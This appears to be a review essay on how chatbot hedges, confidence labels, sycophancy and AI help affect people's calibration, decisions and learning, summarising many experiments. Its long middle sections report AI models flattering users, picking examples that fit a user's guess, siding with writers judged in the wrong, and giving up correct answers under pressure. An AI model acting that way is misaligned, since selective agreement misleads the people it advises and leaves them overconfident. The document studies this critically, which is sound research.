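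Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where a participant happened to see "not sure" on a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" on a middling one or "sure" on a high-confidence one. Compared with the usual explanations, people's confidence in this subset was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

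But their decisions were no more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to choose an answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could see from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one. If they had been allowed to skip questions, as in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments, the same warning could have saved them from costly mistakes.

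Hedges may also work better in the first person. According to a summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but...". Steyvers and colleagues confirmed that first-person hedges lower confidence but didn't compare them with impersonal ones.

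### When confidence labels improve decisions

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) used only impersonal wording, such as "the system is highly confident", and it strongly influenced people's decisions. Their experiment followed the judge-advisor design. In it, 184 people each solved 20 five-option logic puzzles, and each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles (high confidence when it was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

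| | Label fitted | Label was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Appropriate reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, compared with keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Rejecting right advice after a wrong answer, compared with accepting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

In the last two rows, a value above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it. High confidence on wrong advice misled people, but low confidence on right advice did more damage by this measure, because most people who needed the advice turned it down.

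Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "well-calibrated", but these labels also had perfect metacognitive sensitivity. The researchers knew the solutions, so they could label all right advice "high" and all wrong advice "low". No real system can do that, so real confidence scores would probably bring a smaller gain than 20 points. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the puzzles with fitting labels may have been ones where advice would have helped more anyway.

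Participants evidently trusted the labels. But the label fitted on only eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, hardly better than chance. Participants rated advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale), so they may have noticed some of the mismatches, but not enough to ignore the labels.

Fregosi and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight, as Yaniv's students did, because exaggerated confidence would bring them closer to the right weight. But it would harm people who already follow nearly everything a chatbot tells them, and it works only if users don't find out that the confidence is exaggerated.

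### "Probably", 70% and a marked weak step

A chatbot can express the same doubt in several ways, which are useful for different things. Suppose its probabilities are now well calibrated, and its answer about 1 March is right only if three claims are all true: the accountant's notice period is two months (98% probability), it runs from the day she hands in her letter (95%), and her unused holiday counts towards it (75%). If the claims are independent, the answer's chance of being right is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.75, or about 70%.

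| What the chatbot shows | What she can do | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| "You can probably start on 1 March" | Treat the date as unsettled | Whether "probably" means 55% or 90% |
| "70% likely" | Compare the figure with the confidence her decision requires | Which part of the answer may be wrong |
| A mark on the claim about holiday | Check that claim | Whether the answer is safe to act on unchecked |

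Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she can meet a delivery date, and it answers "probably". If breaking a promise would hurt her five times as much as keeping one would help her, Koriat and Goldsmith's rule implies that she should promise the date only if she is more than 83% sure. She can't tell from "probably" whether she has reached that level. Readers also interpret such words differently, and Willems, Albers and Smeets (2020), cited in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), described this variation in Dutch news articles as a risk for miscommunication.

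The 70% figure is a reason not to promise the date yet, and the mark shows her which claim to check. She can ask her employer whether holiday counts towards notice. If it does, the chance that the whole answer is right rises to 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%, and she can promise the date. But if the chatbot has marked the wrong claim, she will check something that was never in doubt and become more confident in an answer that is still wrong.

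Villavicencio and colleagues compared displays much like these. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were right. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer with a score for each, and the fourth saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

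| | No uncertainty shown | One score | Score for each argument | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer, from 1 to 5 | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate or changed their confidence in the AI's answers. The single score and the scored arguments made people less sure of their own answers. Since accuracy didn't improve, this helped only if they had been overconfident, which a five-point scale can't establish. Shading words increased agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. People may have assumed the unshaded words were verified, but the experiment didn't test why agreement rose.

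People who saw the scored arguments checked less than those who saw no uncertainty. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. But they searched on about 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. Their search rate on wrong answers was about the same as the other group's overall rate, so most of the searches they skipped were on correct answers. If that holds up, the display helped them choose what to check, even though the checking didn't improve their answers. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got half of the questions right.

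The displays differed in source and content as well as level of detail. The shading came from the model's internal probabilities, the scores came from prompting the model for its confidence, and only one group saw arguments on both sides. The researchers deliberately kept overconfident scores because current models often produce them. The experiment therefore shows how people react to realistic displays, but not how much they would gain from accurate ones.

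### If every answer carries a hedge

An obvious objection is that a chatbot can hedge everything. "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" appears with both good and bad answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. At most, a constant warning lowers people's trust in general, which helps those who trust the chatbot too much and harms those who don't. Fregosi and colleagues found that people turned down right advice when its label expressed doubt, which suggests the harm can be large. People who give lower ratings to hedged answers in preference data may be behaving sensibly if the hedges they see are mostly uninformative.

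The objection holds for constant hedges, but a hedge is informative if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Its hedges would have an area under the ROC curve of 0.70, a little lower than that of the internal probabilities Steyvers and colleagues measured.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
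| Hedged answers | 16 | 12 | 57% |
| Unhedged answers | 64 | 8 | 89% |

A user who checks only the 28 hedged answers will come across 12 of the 20 errors. If the chatbot hedged on all 100 answers or on none, and she checked 28 at random, she would come across between five and six on average. Selective hedging roughly doubles the number of errors she comes across for the same amount of checking, although eight errors remain among the unhedged answers.

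Hedges become harder to use as the chatbot improves. If it gets 98 answers out of 100 right and hedges at the same rates, it will hedge on about 20 right answers and one wrong one. Nearly every warning will be a false alarm, so the user may reasonably stop reading them. Such a chatbot should hedge much less often, and only on answers that are very doubtful or would have serious consequences if wrong. It can estimate the doubt from its own probabilities, but it can estimate the consequences only if the user has told it what she plans to do with the answer.

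## Agreement from an AI as a source of confidence

Telling a chatbot about a plan helps it judge which mistakes would be serious, but also gives the chatbot something to agree with. If the accountant writes that she is leaning towards the smaller firm, and the chatbot replies that the move would suit her, she will probably feel surer. Whether she should depends on what the chatbot would have replied if she had been leaning the other way.

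Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It differs from hallucination, in which an AI states something that has no basis in reality or in its data. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that a sycophantic reply may be accurate, since flattery often works by leaving out faults. A chatbot could tell the accountant that the pay is better and that a small firm would give her more varied work. Both statements may be true, but they will mislead her if the chatbot leaves out that the partner who wants to hire her may soon retire. Checking each statement, which can catch a hallucination, won't reveal that omission.

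An AI can be sycophantic even while contradicting the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The paper calls this social sycophancy because the reply affirms the person, not the claim.

### What agreement is worth

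Agreement is evidence only if the adviser is more likely to agree with people who are right than with people who are wrong:

odds of being right after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if right / chance of agreement if wrong)

An adviser who would have agreed in either case has a ratio of 1, so its agreement changes nothing.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. If the same models sided with every writer who was in the right, their agreement would multiply the odds that a writer was in the right by 1 / 0.51, or about 2, which would raise a probability of 50% to 66%. Both the multiplier and the resulting probability would be lower if the models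 sometimes sided against writers who were in the right.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 disputes, each told once from each side. With no special instructions, the model cleared both parties in 25% of them. This isn't always a mistake, since some disputes have no guilty party, but a person cleared this way learns nothing about whether she behaved better than her opponent. In 95% of the comparisons that were not ties, the model gave warmer feedback on the same work when the user said "I really like" it.

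### Examples chosen to fit a guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose the accountant has a hunch that most accountants who move to a smaller firm are glad they did. If she is right, 80% are glad, and if she is wrong, 40% are. At first she thinks she is equally likely to be right or wrong. The chatbot then tells her four true stories about accountants who were glad they moved.

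If the chatbot picked the stories at random, each one is twice as likely under her hunch as under the alternative. Her odds double four times, from 1:1 to 16:1, so she should now be 94% confident. But if the chatbot picked the same stories to fit her hunch, it could have found four of them whether or not the hunch was right, so she should still be at 50%.

A chatbot may be only partly sycophantic. If it picks half of its stories to fit her hunch and half at random, the chance that any one story is about a glad accountant is 90% if her hunch is right and 70% if it is wrong. Four such stories multiply her odds by (0.9 / 0.7)⁴, or about 2.7, which raises her confidence to 73%. Agreement from this chatbot is still some evidence for her hunch, but she can discount it correctly only if she knows how sycophantic the chatbot is.

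Batista and Griffiths put the argument in general terms. A person has seen some data *d*₀, settles on a guess *h*\*, and tells the AI. The AI supplies a new example *d*₁, and the person updates her belief in each hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

In the model, a person who repeatedly updates on examples from the world arrives at the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic AI instead draws its examples from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution one would expect if the person's guess were true. Averaged over all the guesses people might make and the examples they would then get, belief in each hypothesis provably stays unchanged, but individuals become more and more convinced of their own guesses.

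Both results appear if 1,000 people start out giving the accountant's hunch a 50% chance of being true, half of them guess that it is true, and each hears one story chosen in this way. Those who hear about a glad accountant raise their estimate to 67%, and those who hear about a sorry one lower it to 25%.

| | Hear of a glad accountant | Hear of a sorry accountant | Average belief in the hunch afterwards |
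|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people who guess that it is true | 400 | 100 | 58% |
| 500 people who guess that it is false | 200 | 300 | 42% |
| Everyone | 600 | 400 | 50% |

With more stories, the two groups move further apart, while the overall average stays at 50% whatever the truth is. Their only mistake is to assume that the AI did not choose its examples to suit them, so the effect does not require vanity or wishful thinking. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a similar model in which the person responds to each validation with a bolder version of the idea, which the AI then validates.

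### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by two".

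The groups saw different kinds of sequences. For a person who guessed "increases by two", a confirming sequence might be 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Both obey the true rule, so neither chatbot showed people anything false.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence from first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
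| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The unmodified chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Compared with people who saw random sequences, its users gained 62 points in confidence and lost 24 points in accuracy, or about 86 points of false certainty. Most of that gap came from the random sequences making people much less sure. The unmodified chatbot raised confidence only slightly, and its main failing was giving people no reason to doubt a wrong guess.

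The comparison with random sequences is the most convincing result, although it was exploratory. Batista and Griffiths had also predicted that confirming sequences would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could be due to chance. Dropout rates also differed, with 16% of the random group leaving without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. If those who left were stuck, the random group's discovery rate of 29.5% is somewhat too high, but dropout on that scale could not produce a fivefold difference.

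It isn't clear that a tendency to please users explains the unmodified chatbot's responses. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for matching examples, or that preference training had taught it to agree. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise people and make them feel intelligent, but not told how to choose sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate with the unmodified chatbot, so praise was evidently not needed to keep people from finding it.

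### Political opinions and quarrels

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people had brief conversations about political topics with chatbots built on four different LLMs. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Political attitudes can't be scored as right or wrong, so greater certainty about them is not necessarily overconfidence. But people who had talked with the sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which a brief conversation about politics is very unlikely to have improved.

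Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy. A one-sided choice of facts caused the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation caused people's enjoyment. This fits the Bayesian argument, in which the harm comes from how evidence is selected. It is less clear how much of this happens in ordinary use. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) write in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, and that only the chatbots made to agree or disagree sometimes did.

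In two experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each person then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The table shows how sycophantic replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the other replies.

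| | Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +2.07 (62%) | +1.55 (43%) | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 (28%) | −1.04 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Neither the friendliness of the reply nor its label significantly affected these judgments, so telling people that the advice comes from an AI would probably not protect them.

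The live chat had no neutral condition. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The one-point difference could therefore mean that agreement made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them less so, or both. We also do not know who was right in these conflicts. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, in which case the critical chatbot misled them.

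The same version of the paper reports that people trusted the agreeable chatbot more. In the live chat, they rated its competence 0.43 points higher and its morality 0.45 points higher on scales from 0 to 7, and were more inclined to use it again. People described the agreeable and critical chatbots as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. In the experiment with labelled replies, agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. This is what we would expect from the Bayesian argument, since selected evidence misleads people only if they think it wasn't selected.

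### Whether agreement changes decisions

People can feel more certain without acting differently, so Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices, most of them with real money at stake. Each of their 1,510 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, which included estimating a tax bill, investing savings and deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some of the chatbots were also told to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

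If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, people who lean in opposite directions should move further apart in their choices. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% expected this. The last row of the table shows the gap between the two groups' average choices, in standard deviations.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that favoured the person's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
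| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured people's leanings but still narrowed the gap by about a fifth, while the more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged. So sycophancy affected decisions mainly by cancelling the benefit of talking to the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people already know the arguments for their own side, so the 38% of arguments on the other side influence them more. People may also expect some flattery and discount it, as the accountant could if she knew that her chatbot picked half of its stories to fit.

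This may also explain why the number game turned out so differently. Participants in that game could learn only from a sequence that broke the rule they had guessed, so they learned nothing from a chatbot that never showed them one. In most decisions, people can still learn something new from a chatbot that mentions even a few opposing considerations.

In these decisions, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Across tasks, the gap was about 0.01 standard deviations wider for each additional percentage point of supporting arguments. If that relationship is causal, an even-handed chatbot would have narrowed the gap more than the ordinary one did.

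On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised their certainty by 0.14. We can't tell from these figures whether the extra certainty was justified, because errors and certainty are on different scales. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by more and reduced errors by less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. We would expect this pattern if agreement produces some false certainty even when the advice helps overall.

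Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-esteem is involved. Their participants had only just read about each task, so probably few were strongly attached to their initial view. Someone who has told her family that she is changing jobs may be less willing to listen to arguments against it.

### Whether users notice

Rathje and colleagues found little sign that people protect themselves by trusting a chatbot less when it always agrees with them. Their participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. But these comparisons were with chatbots that challenged people, so they do not show whether people want more agreement than they already get.

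Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, the ordinary version had no added instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. The versions performed very differently on a test in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The researchers then had 200 people each talk with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

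| | Objective | Ordinary | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure from the simulated user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions after which people changed their opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which people were less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Its trust rating averaged 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary one on any of these ratings. So people penalised too little agreement, but neither rewarded nor penalised too much. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found a tiny penalty for too much agreement. Their participants rated the more sycophantic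 chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

The ratings don't show that people knowingly prefer a chatbot that gives wrong answers. The discussions were about matters of opinion, so participants had no chance to see the strongly sycophantic version abandon a correct answer. The instructions also changed the objective version's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked how it spoke.

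Naveed and Fain's results also count against agreement as the main source of people's confidence. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions of the chatbot. Putting an opinion into words may be enough to make people surer of it, but the experiment had no group without a chatbot to test this. The objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to lower people's confidence, but the evidence for differences across all four versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests.

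### The case for encouragement

One defense of agreeable chatbots is that people often need encouragement more than another objection. Someone with good reasons to change jobs may still put it off for years out of fear, and a chatbot that only lists risks will make this worse. Batista and Griffiths accept that going along with the user is often right in creative work. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research suggesting that some flattery makes people easier to persuade, so a little might help a user accept an unwelcome point.

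Encouragement can be useful, as the reply says, without changing anyone's estimate of the facts. Suppose the accountant thinks there is a 65% chance that she will be glad of the move, and a 50% chance would be enough to justify it. She hesitates only because she is nervous. A chatbot can remind her that she has handled harder changes before, and she can accept the job while still believing the chance is 65%. If it persuades her that the chance is 95%, she will also accept, but she may see no reason to ask who will run the firm after the partner retires. Persuading her in this way would have led her to accept even if the real chance had been 30%.

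Rathje and colleagues found that validation made the conversations enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people more certain. These results suggest that developers could make conversations enjoyable without making people more certain. Du and colleagues similarly distinguish sycophancy from empathy, which involves understanding a person's situation and feelings but does not require endorsing her conclusions.

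There is little evidence so far that sycophantic encouragement gets people to do more. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by similar amounts in every group, but people with the mildly sycophantic version revised less, adding 7 words on average compared with about 15 for those with the objective version. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people whose chatbot took their side were less willing to apologize. Neither study involved a worthwhile but frightening step that people had been putting off, which is where encouragement would be most likely to help.

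## Understanding: what the user can do once the AI is gone

A person can get the right answer from a chatbot, and be as sure of it as she should be, without understanding it. Understanding means grasping why an answer is right, and she can show it by explaining the answer and handling new cases unaided. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, similarly write that understanding requires grasping explanatory relations that support judgment and action, not just correct facts.

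Understanding is more than true belief. If a reliable chatbot tells the accountant that her unused holiday counts towards her notice period, she may have a true belief, and perhaps even knowledge, but she couldn't say what would change if she had used up her holiday. Understanding is also different from the feeling of understanding. In a 2002 experiment, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. They lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices work.

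### Four tests of understanding

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a conclusion follows from certain reasons can explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in a similar case where the reasons, and perhaps the conclusion, differ. Hills developed this account for moral questions, where a person can learn from a trustworthy friend that something is wrong without being able to say why. The account is useful for research on AI because these abilities can be tested.

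Suppose two loan officers, Anna and Ben, each use a chatbot to decide on a bakery's loan application. Their bank lends only if a firm's regular yearly profit is at least 1.25 times its yearly repayments. The bakery made a profit of £60,000 last year and would repay £40,000 a year, which gives a ratio of 1.5. But £15,000 of the profit came from selling a van. The chatbot subtracts this, gets 45,000 / 40,000 = 1.125, and recommends refusing the loan. Both officers refuse, as the bank's rule requires. A week later, they take four tests without the chatbot.

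| Test | Task | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance | Decide on a garage whose profit includes the sale of some land | Subtracts the sale and refuses | Uses the reported profit and approves |
| Explanation | Say why the bakery didn't get the loan | "It can sell the van only once, so that money won't be there next year" | "The ratio was too low" |
| Changed problem | Decide on the bakery again, with the £15,000 now coming from a long-term supply contract | Counts the £15,000, gets 1.5 and approves | Remembers the figures and refuses |
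| Planted error | Check a reply that refuses a café because its profit was only £48,000 after a one-off £12,000 flood repair, with repayments of £40,000 | Adds the repair back, gets 1.5 and objects | Accepts the reply |

The bank could not have told them apart from anything it measured while they were using the chatbot. Both made the right decision, and both might have been 90% sure of it and given the chatbot five stars. Ben may have been more satisfied, because he finished sooner. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since their decisions could stay identical for years as long as they had the chatbot. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a gap between two kinds of evidence. Records of everyday AI use cover many people but do not show whether they are learning, while experiments can test learning but only on a small scale. The paper accepts that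 current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

None of the four tests is perfect. Ben could memorize Anna's explanation, and Anna could fail the first test because she was tired or had forgotten the figure of 1.25. The changed problem is probably the hardest to pass without understanding. Most experiments rely on unaided performance, which depends on memory and effort as well as understanding.

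### School mathematics with and without GPT-4

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al.) reports a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on their own and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to a practice problem.

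The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. A third group had a tutor version of the same chatbot, which the researchers gave the correct solution and common mistakes and instructed to offer hints without revealing the answer. In the table, the score for each chatbot group is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

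| | Books and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Compared with practicing from books, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by nearly half but lowered exam scores by 5.4 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but did not detectably raise or lower exam scores.

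Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying the plain chatbot's answers. The most common message to it was "What is the answer?" It seems less likely that students learned wrong methods from it. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and its logical errors lowered practice scores. But those errors had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, where students who had learned a wrong method should have repeated it. The tutor version both had the correct solutions and withheld them, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The analysis of errors suggests that withholding the answers mattered more.

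The students misjudged what they had learned. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had done worse on the exam or learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done significantly better. They gave these opinions at the end of each session, after taking the exam, so the exam had not corrected them.

### Fact-checking ten days later

The Turkish students took their exam right after practising, whereas *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested people after ten days. Althea is an AI system for checking news claims. The researchers randomly assigned 640 people to one of three groups. One group read Althea's verdict on each claim with the evidence for it. Another used a guided version, in which people chose how to investigate a claim and gave provisional judgments as evidence came in. The third group read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited another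 321 people to check claims themselves, using their usual websites or tools.

At the follow-up, nobody could use Althea. The first three groups judged five claims they had seen before and five new ones, while the group that had done its own searching judged only the new ones.

| Share of claims judged correctly | Unrelated news | Althea's verdict | Guided version | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
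| Right after the task | 59.1% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 73.2% |
| Ten days later, same claims | 49.3% | 57.5% | 58.3% | – |
| Ten days later, new claims | 61.4% | 60.8% | 58.7% | 77.1% |

People who had used Althea kept a small advantage over those who had read the news, but only on claims they had already seen, not on new ones. They had kept some true beliefs but had not become any better at checking claims, even though the guided version was meant to show them how. One of eight people the researchers interviewed about Althea said, "I know why I believe this now, not just what the answer is." That may have been true of the claim that person was looking at, but researchers can check this kind of feeling by testing people on new claims.

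Unlike the plain chatbot in Turkey, Althea did not leave people worse off than the comparison group, probably because the comparison groups did different things. The Turkish students without AI spent the session practising mathematics, while people who read unrelated news got no practice at checking claims. An AI that does the work for people deprives them of practice only if they would otherwise have practised.

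Churina and colleagues conclude that people learn to check claims only by doing it unaided. This goes further than their evidence, which depends on a separately recruited group that did its own searching. Only 45.8% of that group returned after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. The researchers calculate that dropout alone cannot explain the group's whole advantage, but the two rounds of recruitment may have attracted different people. It would also be surprising if one short session, with no feedback on which claims were true, raised accuracy on unrelated claims by 16 percentage points. The instructions allowed any tool, and the researchers did not record which ones people used, so some of the group may have asked a chatbot instead of working unaided.

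The paper is also unclear about how much users of the guided version had to judge for themselves. It says in one place that this version gave no verdict, and in another that users received one after reviewing the evidence.

Neither the Althea groups' extra accuracy nor their extra confidence lasted. Right after the task, the two groups averaged about 4.4 on a five-point confidence scale, compared with 3.8 for those who had read the news. Ten days later, all three groups averaged between 3.7 and 3.9 on the claims they had seen before.

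### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people who were learning something on the job. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had access to a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

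People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about 15 percentage points, and did not finish significantly faster. The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors in it. The gap was largest for finding errors, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, with a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this is how they learned. If so, people who let an AI write their code get less practice at finding errors, the skill they most need to check that code.

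Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| For a question or two at first, then to write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| To check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Only to answer questions about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
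| To write code and explain it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| To write code, followed by questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These figures imply an average of about 51% for people with AI, and therefore about 66% for those without it. People in the last three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. People in the first row resemble Ben, and those in the last row resemble Anna. Both groups had the AI write the code, and their recordings look almost the same until the group in the last row starts asking questions about the code.

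The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Better programmers may ask more questions, so the questions may reflect ability rather than cause the higher scores. The randomized comparison shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but not that asking for explanations would have prevented this.

Unlike the Turkish students, the programmers with AI seemed to notice that they had learned less. They rated their learning lower than the other group did, and some said they felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. They gave these ratings after the quiz, which may have made the gaps obvious.

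### Replications and contrary results

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger randomized experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. People in the AI group could consult GPT-5. For the fraction problems, the researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could solve or skip.

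| Last three problems, without AI | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used AI solved fewer problems once it was gone than people who had worked without it. The gap in the first experiment is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but not weak participants who had copied their answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, the researchers used a test beforehand to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

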